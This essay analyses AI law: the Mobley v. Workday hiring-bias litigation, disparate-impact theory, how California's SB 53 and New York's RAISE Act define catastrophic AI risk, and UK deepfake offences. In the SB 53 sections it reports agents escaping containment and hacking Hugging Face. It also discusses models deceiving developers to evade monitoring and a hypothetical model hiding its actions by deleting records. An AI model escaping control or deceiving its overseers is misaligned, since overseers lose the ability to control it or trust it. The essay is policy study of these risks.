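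She defined that phrase in three parts. Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, and the result must have been something other than a recommendation to hire. Workday must then have passed the result to the employer or rejected the application automatically. One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application. It rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", and an applicant rated "low" could meet the definition.

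Workday objected that employers use its features in different ways and that applicants have different qualifications. Judge Lin replied that the court can decide for all older applicants at once whether the AI system has a disparate impact on them. Workday also warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in the period. She pointed out that this figure ignored the limits in the definition, and that an allegation of widespread discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

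Members can seek an order stopping the practice without showing that they would have got a job, or even that they were qualified. Their injury is having had to compete "on unequal footing". This is a broad idea of harm because it includes people who would have been rejected even in a fair process. Members may have to prove more to claim money.

In July 2025 Judge Lin expanded the case to include applicants whom Workday had processed with the AI features of HiredScore, a company it bought in 2024. In March 2026 she confirmed that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the age statute, as the employment lawyer Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. She later refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

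In June 2026 Judge Lin also allowed claims under California's discrimination law, including from people who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools in the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the same ruling let one plaintiff, Jill Hughes, pursue a disability claim. Hughes has asthma and has survived cancer. In March the judge had dismissed her claim because nothing in the complaint suggested that the software could detect either condition. The new complaint alleged that hiring tools can infer illness from medical leave or from employment gaps that look like treatment and recovery.

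### What the plaintiffs still have to prove

*Mobley* is the best evidence so far that existing law can apply to AI. Laws from the 1960s were enough for the plaintiffs to take a software company to court over tools that thousands of employers use. But the rulings have only decided what the plaintiffs may try to prove, and no court has found that Workday's tools discriminate.

The plaintiffs have had trouble getting evidence. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over the results of its own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, explain that attorney-client privilege covered the tests because Workday's lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice. The magistrate judge also held that Workday did not have to produce its customers' data on applicants because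 it did not control that data, although some of those customers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it. A company can therefore test its software for discrimination, tell the public that it does, and keep the results from the people suing it.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. The news site Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday describes itself as a vendor that made none of the hiring decisions, and contends that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and would not give an opinion on causation.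 In 2025 Judge Lin had expected that graduation years could often stand in for age.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since people join a lawsuit like this because employers rejected them, and their stories will be similar whether or not the software made rejection more likely. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced with the features on and with them off, which requires the employers' data.

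Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, four years after Mobley sued. Even if the plaintiffs then prove a disparity, Workday can try to justify it. For the race claims, it would argue business necessity. The age statute allows an easier defence, that the disparity was based on a reasonable factor other than age.

### How a hiring model acquires a disparity

In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) warn that an AI tool may pass on old discrimination even when the business necessity defense for it is strong, whereas the usual worry is that judges accept weak defenses. They examine data mining, in which a computer searches past records for patterns that predict an outcome, and find that a disparity can enter at several points in the process.

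Suppose a delivery company wants software to pick good drivers. The company has no record of who is "good", so the developer has to choose a *target*, something measurable for the model to predict, such as whether a driver stays for two years. If women have been leaving early because of how managers treat them, the model will learn to score women lower, and the company's own bad management will become a reason not to hire them.

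The model also needs *labels*, which sort past workers into successes and failures. If the labels come from managers' reviews, the model learns any prejudice in those reviews. The records cover only people the company hired, so a group it mostly turned away will have few examples, and the model's predictions for that group will be poor.

*Features*, the facts the model receives about each person, can be too crude to pick out able people in some groups. If the model receives each applicant's school but not their grades, it can't distinguish the best students at an unfashionable school from the worst.

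Finally, a feature can act as a *proxy* for a protected trait. *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (Kim, 2017) cites a company that found the distance between home and work strongly predicted how long employees would stay. In a segregated city, this distance carries much of the same information as race, so deleting race from the data would not remove the disparity.

An employer has its own reasons to fix some of these faults, since better features and more examples would make the tool more accurate as well as fairer. With a proxy, accuracy and fairness can conflict, because the feature that causes the disparity may also be useful for prediction.

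### Is a prediction a justification?

According to Barocas and Selbst, court decisions and the EEOC's guidelines allow an employer to prove business necessity by showing that a practice predicts job performance. Data mining is designed to find such correlations, so an employer that uses a tool built this way tends to already have the evidence for its defence, even if the company's performance records are biased.

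To propose a less harmful alternative, a worker would have to improve on a model they probably can't examine. Barocas and Selbst don't see an easy fix either. There is often no obvious way to remove past discrimination from old records, and adjusting the scores afterwards is legally disputed, as the New Haven firefighters' case showed.

Kim replies that the law can demand more. Asking whether a data-mined model is "job related" is circular if that only means correlated with the job, since the developer built the model out of correlations. Courts developed that question for tests based on a theory of which abilities a job requires. For data mining, Kim would ask what the correlation means and whether a causal link makes it a reliable guide to future behaviour. She also argues that Title VII's text directly prohibits *classification bias*, her term for using any scheme for sorting or scoring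 workers that worsens disadvantage along lines of race, sex or another protected trait.

*Incomprehensible Discrimination* reaches a similar result through a made-up court opinion, set in a fictional US state populated by talking animals, where federal law applies. The police department trains a model on its personnel files, after removing each officer's species. The files include thousands of facts, down to officers' favourite songs. The model predicts a performance index that everyone accepts as fair, and the department hires applicants with a predicted score of at least 120. Before it adopted the model, it had hired carnivores and herbivores in proportion to the population. Now it hires almost only carnivores. Four officers represent the training data:

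| Officer | Diet | Actual performance | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Herbivore | 50 | 100 |
| Bert | Carnivore | 100 | 150 |
| Charles | Herbivore | 150 | 100 |
| Denise | Carnivore | 200 | 150 |

The predictions are correlated with performance (coefficient about 0.45), which was enough for the lower courts in the story. But the model gives both carnivores one score and both herbivores a lower one. It may only distinguish meat-eaters from the rest and assign each group its average. If these four were applicants, the department would hire Bert and reject Charles, who is the better officer by 50 points.

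The fictional supreme court rules against the department. It holds that once the plaintiffs have shown a disparate impact, the employer must explain why the model's factors matter for the job, as an employer easily could for running speed. If nobody can explain the model, the employer loses, because it is in the best position to understand and control the software it chose.

This approach places the burden sensibly, and the 1991 Act partly supports it by requiring the employer to "demonstrate" job-relatedness. The approach also requires more than federal agencies have asked of written exams, which an employer can validate by comparing scores with later performance. Under the Justice Department's 2026 opinion, by contrast, almost any plausibly helpful practice would be acceptable.

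The police model would fail a simpler statistical test, because its scores don't separate good officers from bad ones within each group. But neither this test nor requiring a causal explanation would necessarily stop an employer from using commuting distance. Long commutes tire people of any race, so the employer could explain the correlation and show that it holds within each group. The disparity would remain, because past housing discrimination helped determine who lives far away. Barocas and Selbst think society will eventually have to discuss "what constitutes a tolerable level of disparate impact", a question that better evidence about a model can't answer.

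### Groups that no statute protects

*The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) is about people grouped by traits that are not on the legal list. Companies and public bodies already use groups such as dog owners, sad teenagers, video gamers, single parents, gamblers and poor people to decide which adverts to show, what prices to offer or which services to fund. AI systems also form groups that have no name, based on mouse movements, web traffic or the pixels in a picture. Wachter calls both kinds *algorithmic groups*.

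In North America and Europe, discrimination law protects an algorithmic group only if it overlaps with a protected one, which Wachter says is rare in practice. Single parents might have a claim because most of them are women, but gamers and fast clickers would usually have none. The European Court of Justice has long resisted adding new traits to the list, and Wachter finds that most algorithmic groups would not qualify even if it were more willing. The law tends to protect traits that people can't change, that have little to do with merit, that have a history of oppression, or that are part of a shared social identity. Dog owners, for example, have no history of oppression, and people who move a mouse in a certain way don't know they are a group.

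Wachter answers that AI can make a trait *artificially immutable*. Slow clicking isn't innate, but a person can't change a habit to satisfy a rule they can't discover. She identifies five sources of the problem. In hiring, the criteria may be opaque, so the applicant never learns them, or too vague to act on. They may be unstable and change when the developer retrains the model. They may rest on involuntary or invisible signals. And they may not match any social concept, so applicants can't describe what they did wrong or find others in the same position.

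She proposes reforming or reinterpreting discrimination law so that the test is whether people have control over the criteria and can still pursue important goals. In her view, good criteria are stable, transparent, backed by evidence and ethically acceptable. For example, a student who knows that a university wants high grades can study for them. She connects this proposal with her earlier work on a "right to reasonable inferences", which would require organisations to justify the conclusions they draw from people's data.

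#### When is such sorting wrong?

Wachter accepts that AI can find useful patterns that people miss and can group candidates in "unexpected but useful ways". She also concedes that such sorting lacks what usually makes discrimination wrong, the assumption that one group is worth more than another. Marking down applicants who click slowly, for example, does not require a belief that they are worth less.

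Lack of control can't be enough to make sorting wrong either. An airline may reject a trainee pilot for slow reactions, even if the trainee can't improve them, because reaction time matters in a cockpit. A bank may stop a payment because the customer's typing looks unusual, and it has to keep the rule secret so that thieves don't learn to imitate the customer. A shop that shows dog owners more adverts for dog food hardly harms anyone.

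Human decisions fail Wachter's standards too. A manager's hunch about a candidate is often opaque, vague and inconsistent from day to day, and the law generally allows it as long as it isn't a cover for bias against a protected group. The objection to AI therefore has to rest partly on scale, since many firms may share the same software.

This suggests a narrower rule than a general right to control. Sorting people by an unprotected trait is most wrong when the stakes are high, nobody has shown that the trait is relevant, and the person has few alternatives. By that test, the applicants in the résumé experiment have a strong complaint, since models marked them down for doing their own writing, while the slow trainee pilot has none. But a court would have to decide what counts as important and relevant, and supporters of law-based definitions want to avoid such open-ended judgements.

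### If the plaintiffs won everything

Suppose Judge Lin approves the classes, and the plaintiffs then prove that Workday's tools unlawfully disadvantage applicants by race, sex, age and disability. She could order Workday to remove the disparities, which would affect hiring at many of the more than 11,500 organisations that use its software.

Even if the plaintiffs won, the judgment would not cover some discrimination. Only people who had joined the collective could share in damages on the federal age claim. A win would also not decide another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, which Judge Lin dismissed in June 2026 because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it. Applicants screened out by an employer's own criteria, as in the spreadsheet example, would have no claim against Workday and would have to sue the employer.

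Other applicants would have suffered no discrimination in the legal sense. A bookkeeper might write "accounts payable" on her résumé, apply for a job that asks for "invoice processing", and get a "low" score because the software doesn't connect the two. She may receive the same score at the next fifty firms. If the software makes this mistake equally often for every protected group, the mistake has no disparate impact. Workday could fully obey the court's order without correcting it, and the verdict would give the bookkeeper no right to see her score or to have a person read her application.

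## California and New York: conduct that would be a crime if a human did it

Discrimination law can apply to an employer and perhaps its software supplier, but it doesn't cover cases where an AI model acts by itself and injures people regardless of their race, sex or age. California and New York have passed laws that address such cases for *frontier models*, the most powerful general-purpose AI systems. These laws use criminal law to help define the disasters that developers must plan for.

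Legislators in both states ask whether a human would have committed a crime by doing the same thing, but they have changed which crimes count several times. An early draft in 2024 apparently covered any crime. The definition now in force in California lists four crimes, and New York will use the same definition from 1 January 2027.

### From any crime to four

The test goes back at least to SB 1047, a California bill by Senator Scott Wiener. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the March 2024 version, lists among the "hazardous capabilities" the ability to do at least $500 million of damage through autonomous conduct that "would be criminal if done by a human". Under this paraphrase, even a minor offence would qualify if it caused that much damage.

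By June the bill had a stricter test. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the model's conduct had to amount to "a serious or violent felony" if a human did it "with the requisite mental state". California's Penal Code lists serious and violent felonies, and courts use these lists mainly in sentencing. They include murder, robbery and arson, but not ordinary theft, however large. A model that tricked a bank out of a billion dollars would therefore not have met this test.

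The version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that the California Legislature passed in August solved this by covering any Penal Code crime "that requires intent, recklessness, or gross negligence". That includes theft and involuntary manslaughter, which can mean killing someone through gross carelessness.

All three versions also had a catch-all. Its final wording covered "other grave harms to public safety and security" as severe as the listed ones, so a harm could count even if it would not have been a crime for a human to cause it. The scope of the catch-all was debatable. In the comments on *Guide to SB 1047*, an online explainer, one reader thought judges could easily stretch the phrase, while another was confident they would hold the state to the bill's wording.

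Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, had no catch-all. According to the California Assembly's analysis, in July 2025 it covered extortion, theft and any serious or violent felony. By September, the bill listed murder and assault instead of all serious or violent felonies. Newsom signed this version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), on 29 September 2025.

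New York started with a bill close to SB 1047 and ended up with SB 53's approach. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered crimes of intent, recklessness or gross negligence, according to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The text reproduced in *RTFB the RAISE Act* had no catch-all and counted a harm as a "critical harm" only if it came from a weapon of mass destruction or from a crime by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

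Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). The Assembly version of the amendment, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, replaced the old definition with California's, almost word for word. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quoted the same definition in November. The state's online code, in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives its effective date as 1 January 2027.

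| Version | Crimes that count | Minimum harm | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | Any | $500 million | Yes |
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Serious or violent felonies | Mass casualties or $500 million | Yes |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Crimes of intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Mass casualties or $500 million | Yes |
| RAISE, June 2025 | Crimes of intent, recklessness or gross negligence | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion | No |
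| SB 53, July 2025 | Extortion, theft, and serious or violent felonies | More than 100 people, or more than $1 billion | No |
| SB 53 as signed, and RAISE from 2027 | Murder, assault, extortion and theft | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | No |

SB 53 became broader in one respect when its threshold fell from more than 100 victims to more than 50. But it still doesn't cover a disaster that involves none of the listed crimes and doesn't qualify in any other way.

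### The routes to a catastrophe

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act define a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to harm of that size in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of the things in this table.

| What the model does | Only if no human meaningfully oversees it? | Depends on illegality? |
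|---|---|---|
| Gives expert-level help to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | No | No |
| Carries out a cyberattack | Yes | Not expressly |
| Does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it | Yes | Yes |
| Evades the control of its developer or user | No | No |

Only the listed crimes refer to existing law. Most cyberattacks are crimes, but neither Act defines "cyberattack" or requires the attack to be illegal. Evading control need not resemble a crime. For example, a model could keep running its task on a power company's computers after being told to stop, and accidentally cause a blackout that kills 60 people. That could qualify even without any intent to cause harm or any theft.

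The requirement that no human oversees the model excludes a more familiar danger, a person using a model to commit a crime. The July 2025 version of SB 53 covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", but the final text covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful supervision. If a criminal gang uses a model to write malicious software and directs it at every step, the attack is outside this route even if it does $2 billion of damage. Only the weapons route clearly covers a model that helps a human criminal.

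#### What the Acts leave out

Both Acts exclude some risks altogether:

- *Public information.* A risk does not count if it comes from information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.
- *Lawful federal activity.* If the US military lawfully uses a model to design a weapon, the danger does not count, however many people the weapon could kill.
- *Other software.* If a model is one part of a larger system, the developer is not responsible for harm to which the model did not materially contribute.
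- *Share prices.* A fall in the value of equity is not damage to property or loss of it.

The federal exclusion leaves out harms because the conduct is lawful, whereas the crime test includes them because the conduct would be a crime. Outside the crime route, a harm can count whether or not it is lawful, unless the federal government causes it lawfully. SB 1047's exclusions did not cover federal activity or share prices. Legislators added both exclusions to SB 53 between July and September 2025.

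### What a company must do about these risks

SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but SB 53 contains no such ban. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The definition of catastrophic risk therefore determines which dangers the plan must cover, but does not require developers to withhold a model that poses them.

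All frontier developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. An incident qualifies in one of four ways:

- A catastrophic risk has become an actual harm.
- Someone has stolen, altered or gained access to a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it works, and this has led to death or bodily injury.
- The developer or user has lost control of a model, and this has caused death or bodily injury.
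- A model has deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The loss-of-control category does not require a crime, and one injured person is enough to meet its harm threshold, which is far lower than the threshold for catastrophic risk. Only the deception category can apply before anyone is hurt.

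As with New York City's bias audits, companies decide for themselves whether they have anything to report. The public can report incidents too, but the reports are exempt from public records law in both states, so outsiders cannot easily see how a company has interpreted the definition. California will publish anonymised totals every year from 2027.

### Three incidents

Suppose a hospital group lets a frontier model adjust drug orders overnight without human supervision. After a software update, the model confuses two units of measurement, and patients receive ten times the right dose. By morning, 60 of them have died.

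The accident meets SB 53's size threshold, because a single error killed more than 50 people. But the model was careless, and a careless killing is not murder. The error was not an assault either, and the model did not evade anyone's control, because it was doing the job the hospital had given it. The risk of such an accident is therefore not a "catastrophic risk" under the Act. The developer might still have to report the deaths as a loss of control, but the Act does not define that phrase, and a company could reasonably argue that a model that makes a mistake within its assigned task is still under control.

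SB 1047 would probably have covered the hospital case if the carelessness was gross, because a human who killed 60 people that way could be guilty of involuntary manslaughter. If the carelessness was ordinary, a regulator could still have argued that the bill's catch-all provision applied. The original RAISE Act would not have covered the deaths, because it required at least 100 victims.

Suppose an unsupervised model sends false invoices to a large bank and persuades it to transfer $1.2 billion. If a human did this, it would be theft by false pretences, which SB 53 lists. The loss is above $1 billion and comes from a single incident, so SB 53's definition covers it. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would also have covered it. Under the June 2024 draft of SB 1047, a regulator would have had to rely on the catch-all provision.

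In the last case, an investment fund lets a model trade shares. The model estimates from public accounts that a manufacturer is worth much less than investors believe, and lawfully bets against it. Other investors notice and sell, and the manufacturer's shares lose $5 billion in value. The loss is more than four times as large as the bank's, but a human making these trades would not have committed a crime, and the model stayed under its owner's control. Lost share value does not count as lost property either.

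There are good reasons to leave the trading case out. If the shares were overpriced, the model only helped the market discover this, and regulators do not treat it as a disaster when a human sells overpriced shares. But the rule on share prices also excludes losses caused by unlawful conduct. If the model had driven the price down by spreading false rumours, the $5 billion loss would still not count, even though a human might have gone to prison for doing the same thing.

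#### Crime, size or a single incident?

The hospital case shows what the crime test excludes. Changing the facts of the other cases shows that several of the remaining limits are unrelated to crime.

| Version of the facts | What keeps it out of the definition |
|---|---|
| A model kills 60 patients through carelessness | The crime test |
| A model kills 40 patients in a way that would be murder | The size limit |
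| A model steals $900 million | The size limit |
| A model steals $1,000 from each of 1.2 million people over a year | Probably the single-incident limit |
| A gang directs a model through a $1.2 billion theft | The requirement that no human oversees it |
| A model trades lawfully and shares lose $5 billion | The crime test and the rule on share prices |

The thefts of $1,000 add up to the same $1.2 billion that the bank lost. The July 2025 version of the bill would have covered them, because the harm could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Legislators later shortened this to "a single incident". The change matters particularly for AI because a model can repeat a small fraud a million times at little cost, and many of the most likely harms from AI would be spread across many incidents.

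The size limit has already mattered. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of the environment meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The incident resembled two of the Act's routes to catastrophe, since a human who broke into a company's computers could expect to be prosecuted, and the agents had also escaped their developer's control. But without deaths, injuries or a billion-dollar loss, it could have been reportable only under the deception category.

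SB 1047 would have required reports of some near misses. Its definition of a safety incident covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The hack might well have met this definition. An early version of SB 53 would also have required reports of the theft of a model's weights, whether or not anyone was hurt.

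### Can a model commit something like murder?

Most serious crimes combine an act with a state of mind. California's Penal Code defines murder as an unlawful killing "with malice aforethought", meaning the killer intended death or consciously disregarded a danger to life. Theft generally requires an intent to keep someone else's property. Giving a patient a fatal dose can be murder or an innocent mistake, depending on what the person giving it intended or knew.

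The definition in SB 53 covers conduct by a model that would be one of the four crimes if it "had been committed by a human." This avoids the question of whether a model is a person or deserves punishment, but the definition does not specify what mental state a developer should assume the hypothetical human had.

Murder and an accident can consist of the same act, so conduct alone can't distinguish them. If only conduct mattered, the 60 overdoses would count as murder, and so would every other fatal error, which would make the word "murder" pointless.

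The June 2024 draft of SB 1047 came close to this result. It referred to a human "with the requisite mental state". That phrase, which was gone by August, seems to mean that the reader should assume the state of mind and consider only whether the acts fit. Giving the overdoses with malice would be murder, so they would arguably have passed the test. For deaths, the draft's definition was in effect based on harm, though written in the language of criminal law.

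A court could instead infer a state of mind from behaviour, as it does with people. Prosecutors can't observe a defendant's intention, so they rely on evidence such as planning and concealment. Suppose the hospital's model had switched off an alarm before changing the doses and then deleted the record. In a human, that would be strong evidence of intent. This is probably the most workable reading, but it assumes that behaviour is evidence of the same state of mind in a model as in a person. The model may have deleted the record because its training rewarded tidy files, rather than to hide something.

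On the most demanding reading, the model itself must have had something equivalent to malice. A developer could look for this in the model's written reasoning or internal workings, but would first need a theory of what it means for a machine to intend or know something. As Kolt and colleagues warned, intent may not transfer well from humans to AI systems. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act settles which reading is right.

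The problem of judging a model's intentions is smaller when a developer is planning ahead. An engineer can test whether a model lies to get money or ignores a danger to life, and put the results in the company's risk assessment without deciding whether the model has intentions. After a disaster, that judgment is harder to avoid, because the company has 15 days to decide whether what happened was like murder or like an accident.

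By removing gross negligence, legislators gave up the standard that is easiest to apply to a machine. A court decides whether someone was grossly negligent by comparing what they did with what a reasonable person would have done. It can make that comparison for a drug-ordering system without knowing anything about the system's mental state. Murder and theft require a court to examine mental state, which is the inquiry least suited to software.

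#### One word, two crimes

SB 1047 referred to crimes in California's Penal Code, and the original RAISE Act to those in New York's. The present definition names the crimes without saying whose criminal law applies. New York legislators copied California's wording to bring the two laws closer together, but if each state uses its own criminal law, the same wording has two meanings. In New York, recklessly injuring someone can be assault. In California, assault is an unlawful attempt to injure someone violently, and recklessness alone is generally not enough. If an unsupervised model recklessly caused serious injuries to 60 people in one incident, New York could treat this as assault while California did not.

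### Should AI follow the law?

The crime test is related to a broader proposal that developers should train AI systems to obey the law. Kolt and colleagues call this *legal alignment*. They use the term to include research on making models comply with laws made by legitimate institutions, using legal methods of interpretation to guide models' reasoning, and borrowing legal concepts to make AI systems more trustworthy. For example, a model that interpreted its instructions in light of their purpose, as a good judge interprets a statute, might be less likely to exploit a loophole in them.

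This gives the crime test some support. People have spent centuries working out which acts are intolerable. A developer who trained a model never to do what would be theft for a human would have a clear aim and a way to measure success, and the model would be less likely to steal.

But a model that follows the law has to do much more than avoid the four crimes listed in SB 53. Most law is not criminal. The civil law of negligence, for example, would require a hospital to take reasonable care with drug doses, and a legally aligned model would presumably try to meet the same standard. So the argument for legal alignment supports a wider definition than the one in SB 53.

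Perfect obedience to the law would not prevent every large harm either. The trading model broke no law, and a model could comply with every statute while doing damage that no legislature had foreseen. Kolt and colleagues accept that law is a minimum standard. A 2026 article, *Superintelligence and Law*, raises the more distant problem that AI agents may eventually use, write, interpret and enforce the law as well as being subject to it. If that happens, a definition based on existing law will depend partly on rules that AI helped to make.

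### Why legislators narrowed the test

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for reasons other than the crime test. In the veto message, which the California Assembly quotes, he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted a solution "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then appointed a group of experts, and Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow their report. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* uses the group's phrase for the approach, "trust, but verify".

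*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies choose and disclose their own safety practices, and the state checks them. On this view, the law does not need to cover every harm, because its purpose is to help legislators write better laws later.

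Legislators made the final round of cuts to the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly's September 2025 analysis. They dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The changes also included "narrowing and refining various definitions". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill, while Anthropic, one of the companies it would regulate, supported it.

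A short list of crimes helps developers, because a company can design tests for theft and extortion more easily than for every Penal Code offence that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The catch-all in SB 1047 was even harder to test for, since a company would have had to guess which other harms a court might find comparable. Both points are versions of the fair-notice argument for law-based definitions. They are strongest when a company faces a ban on releasing its product, as it would have under SB 1047. They are weaker for SB 53, where a broader definition would mainly mean a longer plan and more reports.

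The March 2026 amendment brought New York's rules closer to California's, so companies don't have to work with two definitions. It also removed the original Act's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York kept some stronger provisions, however. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can carry penalties of up to $3 million. A dedicated office can issue further rules, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

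#### The critics' case

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry, giving up provisions on safety and liability. The Assembly's own account of the cuts largely supports this. Some of the cuts may still have been justified, since opponents of a bill can have good reasons, but the lobbying makes it hard to present the final definition as simply the product of the experts' advice.

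The Hugging Face hack gave critics a better argument. Wiener told Pho that Newsom was wrong to choose the narrower law over SB 1047. The incident also undermines the reasoning behind SB 53. If the law's purpose is to collect evidence before a disaster, near misses are among the most useful evidence, and the September 2025 cuts removed most of them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, who think SB 53 was a critical first step, agree that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

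Newsom has since moved towards the critics. According to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), he ordered state agencies in September 2026 to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. They include wider incident reporting, safety standards set by the state, independent testing, and powers to shut down a model in an emergency and to limit AI systems that design their own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

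Legislators would have to enact most of these proposals. Wider reporting could cover incidents like the Hugging Face hack, which the size limit now excludes. The governor's summary does not mention the list of crimes. Unless legislators change that list too, a developer could still omit from its catastrophe plan the risk of a careless overdose that kills 60 people.

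## AI-made sexual images and Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 also uses criminal law to define the harms it covers, but it applies to what people see online. Social networks and some other websites must protect adults from illegal content, and must protect children from some legal content as well. Ministers had planned a duty to protect adults from harmful legal content too, but dropped it in November 2022. Three years later, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to make millions of sexualised pictures, many of them from photographs of real people. Some of these pictures were illegal, some were lawful, and some were lawful to make but not to share.

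### The duty that ministers dropped

The original bill covered content that was likely enough to cause serious harm to "an appreciable number" of children or adults. In July, Dorries (2022), then the minister in charge of the bill, listed the content she expected this to include. For adults, the list included harassment, false health advice and "real or manufactured intimate images" circulated without the subject's consent.

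The duty applied only to the largest and riskiest platforms, and it was light. A platform had to assess the risk from the listed content, say in its terms of service how it treated that content, and apply those terms consistently. It could either promise to delete fake intimate images or allow them freely.

Dorries's successor, Michelle Donelan, removed the duty four months later. The government's announcement, *New protections for children and free speech added to internet laws*, offered adults a "triple shield" instead. Platforms would have to remove illegal content, enforce their own terms of service, and give adults tools to hide some kinds of lawful content. The duties to protect children stayed in the bill.

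Donelan's main argument was that a platform has a reason to delete anything doubtful, because it can be fined up to 10% of its turnover for breaking the rules. Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day, 1% of them harmful, and its software catches 95% of the harmful posts but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If the platform deleted every flagged post, it would remove 9,500 harmful posts and 49,500 harmless ones each day.

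Critics also feared what later ministers might do with the list. The government planned to put it in secondary legislation, which ministers can change without a new Act. Dorries presented this as an advantage because ministers could add new harms quickly. But according to Slaughter and May's *UK Government scraps controversial proposals to tackle legal but harmful content*, nine senior Conservatives warned her that a future government, perhaps a Labour one, could use the bill to restrict free speech.

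Carnegie UK replied in *Online Safety Bill and the "harmful but legal" debate* (2022) that the critics had misread the bill, which did not require platforms to remove anything lawful. The charity was right about the text, but a company that has to explain itself to a regulator may still delete lawful posts to be safe, so the reply only partly answers Donelan.

A weakness of the triple shield is that its tools for hiding content protect only the viewer, so they don't help a woman whose neighbours are looking at a fake sexual picture of her.

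Requiring platforms to act only on illegal content doesn't necessarily leave speech freer. A government that wants them to act on something new then has a reason to make it a crime, and the person who posts it can go to prison. When the British government announced that it was dropping the duty covering legal content harmful to adults, it also promised to criminalise encouraging self-harm and sharing intimate images without consent.

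### When each act became a crime

Parliament had already made it a crime in 2015 to disclose a private sexual photograph in order to cause distress. But the official notes to the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015* explain that a picture did not count if it was sexual only because someone had altered it, for example by merging an ordinary photograph of one person with a sexual photograph of another. The offence therefore left out most *deepfakes*, which are realistic fake pictures or videos of real people.

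Parliament later closed this gap in stages. The table covers the law in England and Wales on realistic fakes that show an adult in an "intimate state" without their consent.

| From | Sharing it | Creating it | Requesting it | Making or supplying a tool for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April 2015 | Generally lawful | Generally lawful | Generally lawful | Generally lawful |
| 31 January 2024 | Crime | Generally lawful | Generally lawful | Generally lawful |
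| 6 February 2026 | Crime | Crime | Crime | Generally lawful |
| 29 June 2026 | Crime | Crime | Crime | Crime |

"Generally lawful" means no offence specifically covered the conduct. Someone who kept sending such pictures to the victim might still have been guilty of harassment.

The sharing offence in the *Online Safety Act 2023* covers a picture that "shows, or appears to show" a person in an intimate state, so it includes fakes. Prosecutors no longer have to prove that the sharer meant to cause distress, although that intention raises the maximum sentence to two years.

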